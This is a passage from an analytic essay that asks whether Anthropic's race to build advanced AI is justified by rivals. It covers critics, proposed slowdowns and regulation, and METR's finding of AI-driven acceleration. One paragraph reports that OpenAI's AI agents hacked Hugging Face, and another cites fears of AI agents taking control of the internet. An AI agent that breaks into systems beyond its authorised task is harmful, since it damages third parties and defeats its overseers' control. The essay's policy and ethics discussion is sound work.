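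Carlsmith is stricter than Amodei about what could justify the work. Amodei thinks the expected benefits to medicine and living standards are a reason to build AI even without a rival, if it can be done safely. Carlsmith thinks trying to build superintelligence is unjustified if the replacement claim is false. It could still be reasonable for him to join a company that he thinks shouldn't need to exist, much as George might take the laboratory job to keep out a zealot. But George would be trying to slow his employer's work, while Carlsmith expects to improve his employer's product, which may also help the company stay ahead.

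The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that AI developers impose a risk of death on people who haven't consented to it, and that reducing the total risk wouldn't by itself give Anthropic permission to endanger everyone. A company could reply, like the director of the drone company, that everyone would have reason to agree to a project that reduced a danger they all share.

That reply depends on the project being the lesser evil, which is disputed. It also appeals to what people would say if asked, although there is time to ask them. AI companies have had years to seek approval through legislatures, whereas Jim has a few minutes to question the captives. An elected government could also weigh the companies' profits against the risk to everyone.

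Others want Anthropic to stop now. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement in which prominent people condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The institute's chair, the physicist Max Tegmark, also criticised the company. Anthropic cannot answer these critics by saying that a rival is doing the same, since they could condemn the rival too. It would have to show that its own withdrawal would leave the world worse off.

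### The replacement claim in 2026

If Anthropic had closed in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI would still have been developing powerful models. In that sense the replacement claim was true. But that doesn't show that these rivals would have kept going at the same speed if Anthropic had offered to slow down with them.

Amodei tested this in September, when he published an essay calling on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that he feared a group of AI agents could take control of the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

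1. outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's;
2. industry and democratic governments would together govern the pace of development;
3. the United States would seek co-operation on safety with China, while continuing to restrict exports.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two depend on rivals and governments.

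The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump did not. The rivals' support makes it harder to argue that nobody else would ever slow down. Orion's offer was worth making with only an 8 per cent chance that Lyra would accept and comply. But supporting a general appeal requires little of a company, and companies can all favour a slower race while disagreeing about who should slow down first.

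Actual pauses are better evidence than company statements. OpenAI stopped some training runs for two weeks after its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Mowshowitz points out that America didn't lose to China as a result. Earlier, in June, the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. These interruptions show that a company can pause and survive, but they were too short to show how rivals would respond to a pause of six months or a year, when customers and researchers might start to leave.

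Meanwhile, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and found that the benchmark scores of its models had improved 1.9 times as quickly since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive, though people are poor at estimating such effects. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

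Calling for a joint slowdown while continuing to race is consistent, because slowing down alone might achieve nothing. But the speed of Anthropic's progress weakens the replacement claim in another way. Anthropic blacked out parts of METR's report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this was because explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and given others a roadmap for going faster.

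If he is right, Anthropic knows how to do something its rivals can't yet do. They would need time to replace its work, so a pause could delay progress somewhat. The secrecy may be wise, since it limits how much Anthropic speeds up the field. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how long Anthropic's lead is, which determines whether its promise to delay applies.

A company that defends itself by pointing to careless rivals should also support rules that would restrain those rivals, because regulation could be a less harmful way to prevent the same danger. Anthropic has done this to some extent. In October it circulated a draft bill that would require independent evaluations and let a judge suspend a dangerous model at the government's request. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious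 injuries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but said it was weaker than a competing proposal in Congress.

The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Amodei went further in November, when he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. These limits would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so a company that sincerely feared a race would have good reason to want them. A market leader might also want them to stop others from catching up, so we can't infer a company's motive from its support.

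### What conditional promises show about motive

Amodei says that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits will be great, and he believes it can be made safe. Only the first concerns a rival. If every other developer stopped tomorrow, the benefits would still give Anthropic a reason to continue, though more slowly. Anthropic therefore needs a rival to justify building AI only when it lacks adequate safeguards, since version 3.4 commits it to wait for those safeguards when no rival is close.

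If Anthropic kept working after its rivals had stopped, that would therefore not show that they had been a pretext. Rotblat's colleagues were in a different position if Germany was their only reason for building a bomb. It would suggest a pretext if Anthropic's rivals had clearly fallen behind or become careful, and Anthropic carried on without containing the risk.

Amodei also writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". He doesn't add that others would have to stop too, which seems to contradict the company's reason for dropping its old promise, but the two can be reconciled. If nobody can build AI safely, Anthropic's version will be no better than a rival's, so the lesser-evil argument fails. Anthropic can still argue for carrying on if it could build AI safely but needs more time than its rivals will allow. Amodei's sentence doesn't cover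 this second case, which is the dangerous one.

A promise to delay if others are far behind requires nothing of a company until they are. A company indifferent to risk would make it as readily as one constrained by competition, because the promise would look good and might never apply. Decisions that have already cost money are more informative. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answers criticism from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, with a list of such decisions, including delaying a powerful model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

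Calvin lists evidence to the contrary, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, the abandoned promise to pause, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment fits badly with Amodei's essay, in which he says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A company that believes it can do good only from first place will have a reason to race as long as it has competitors.

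The timing also raises suspicion, though the dates fit both the critics' explanation and the company's. Anthropic gave up its promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold for automated research. The old policy had a similar threshold and required the company to put safeguards in place first. Critics can say that Anthropic removed the rule just as the rule was about to become burdensome. Anthropic can answer that this is when a company would discover that a rule written in 2023 no longer worked, and that it had provided for careless rivals since 2024.

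Anthropic's incentives are also changing. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, trading in the company's shares was due to begin on 19 November, and the founders had warned investors that developing AI safely might require slowing progress. The warning makes it easier to slow down later, because shareholders were told this might happen. Anthropic could make its promise more credible by naming the competitors it has in mind, saying how large a lead counts as significant, and letting outside evaluators decide when the condition is met. An indifferent company would have good reason to avoid all of this, because it could no longer decide for itself that a rival was always too close.
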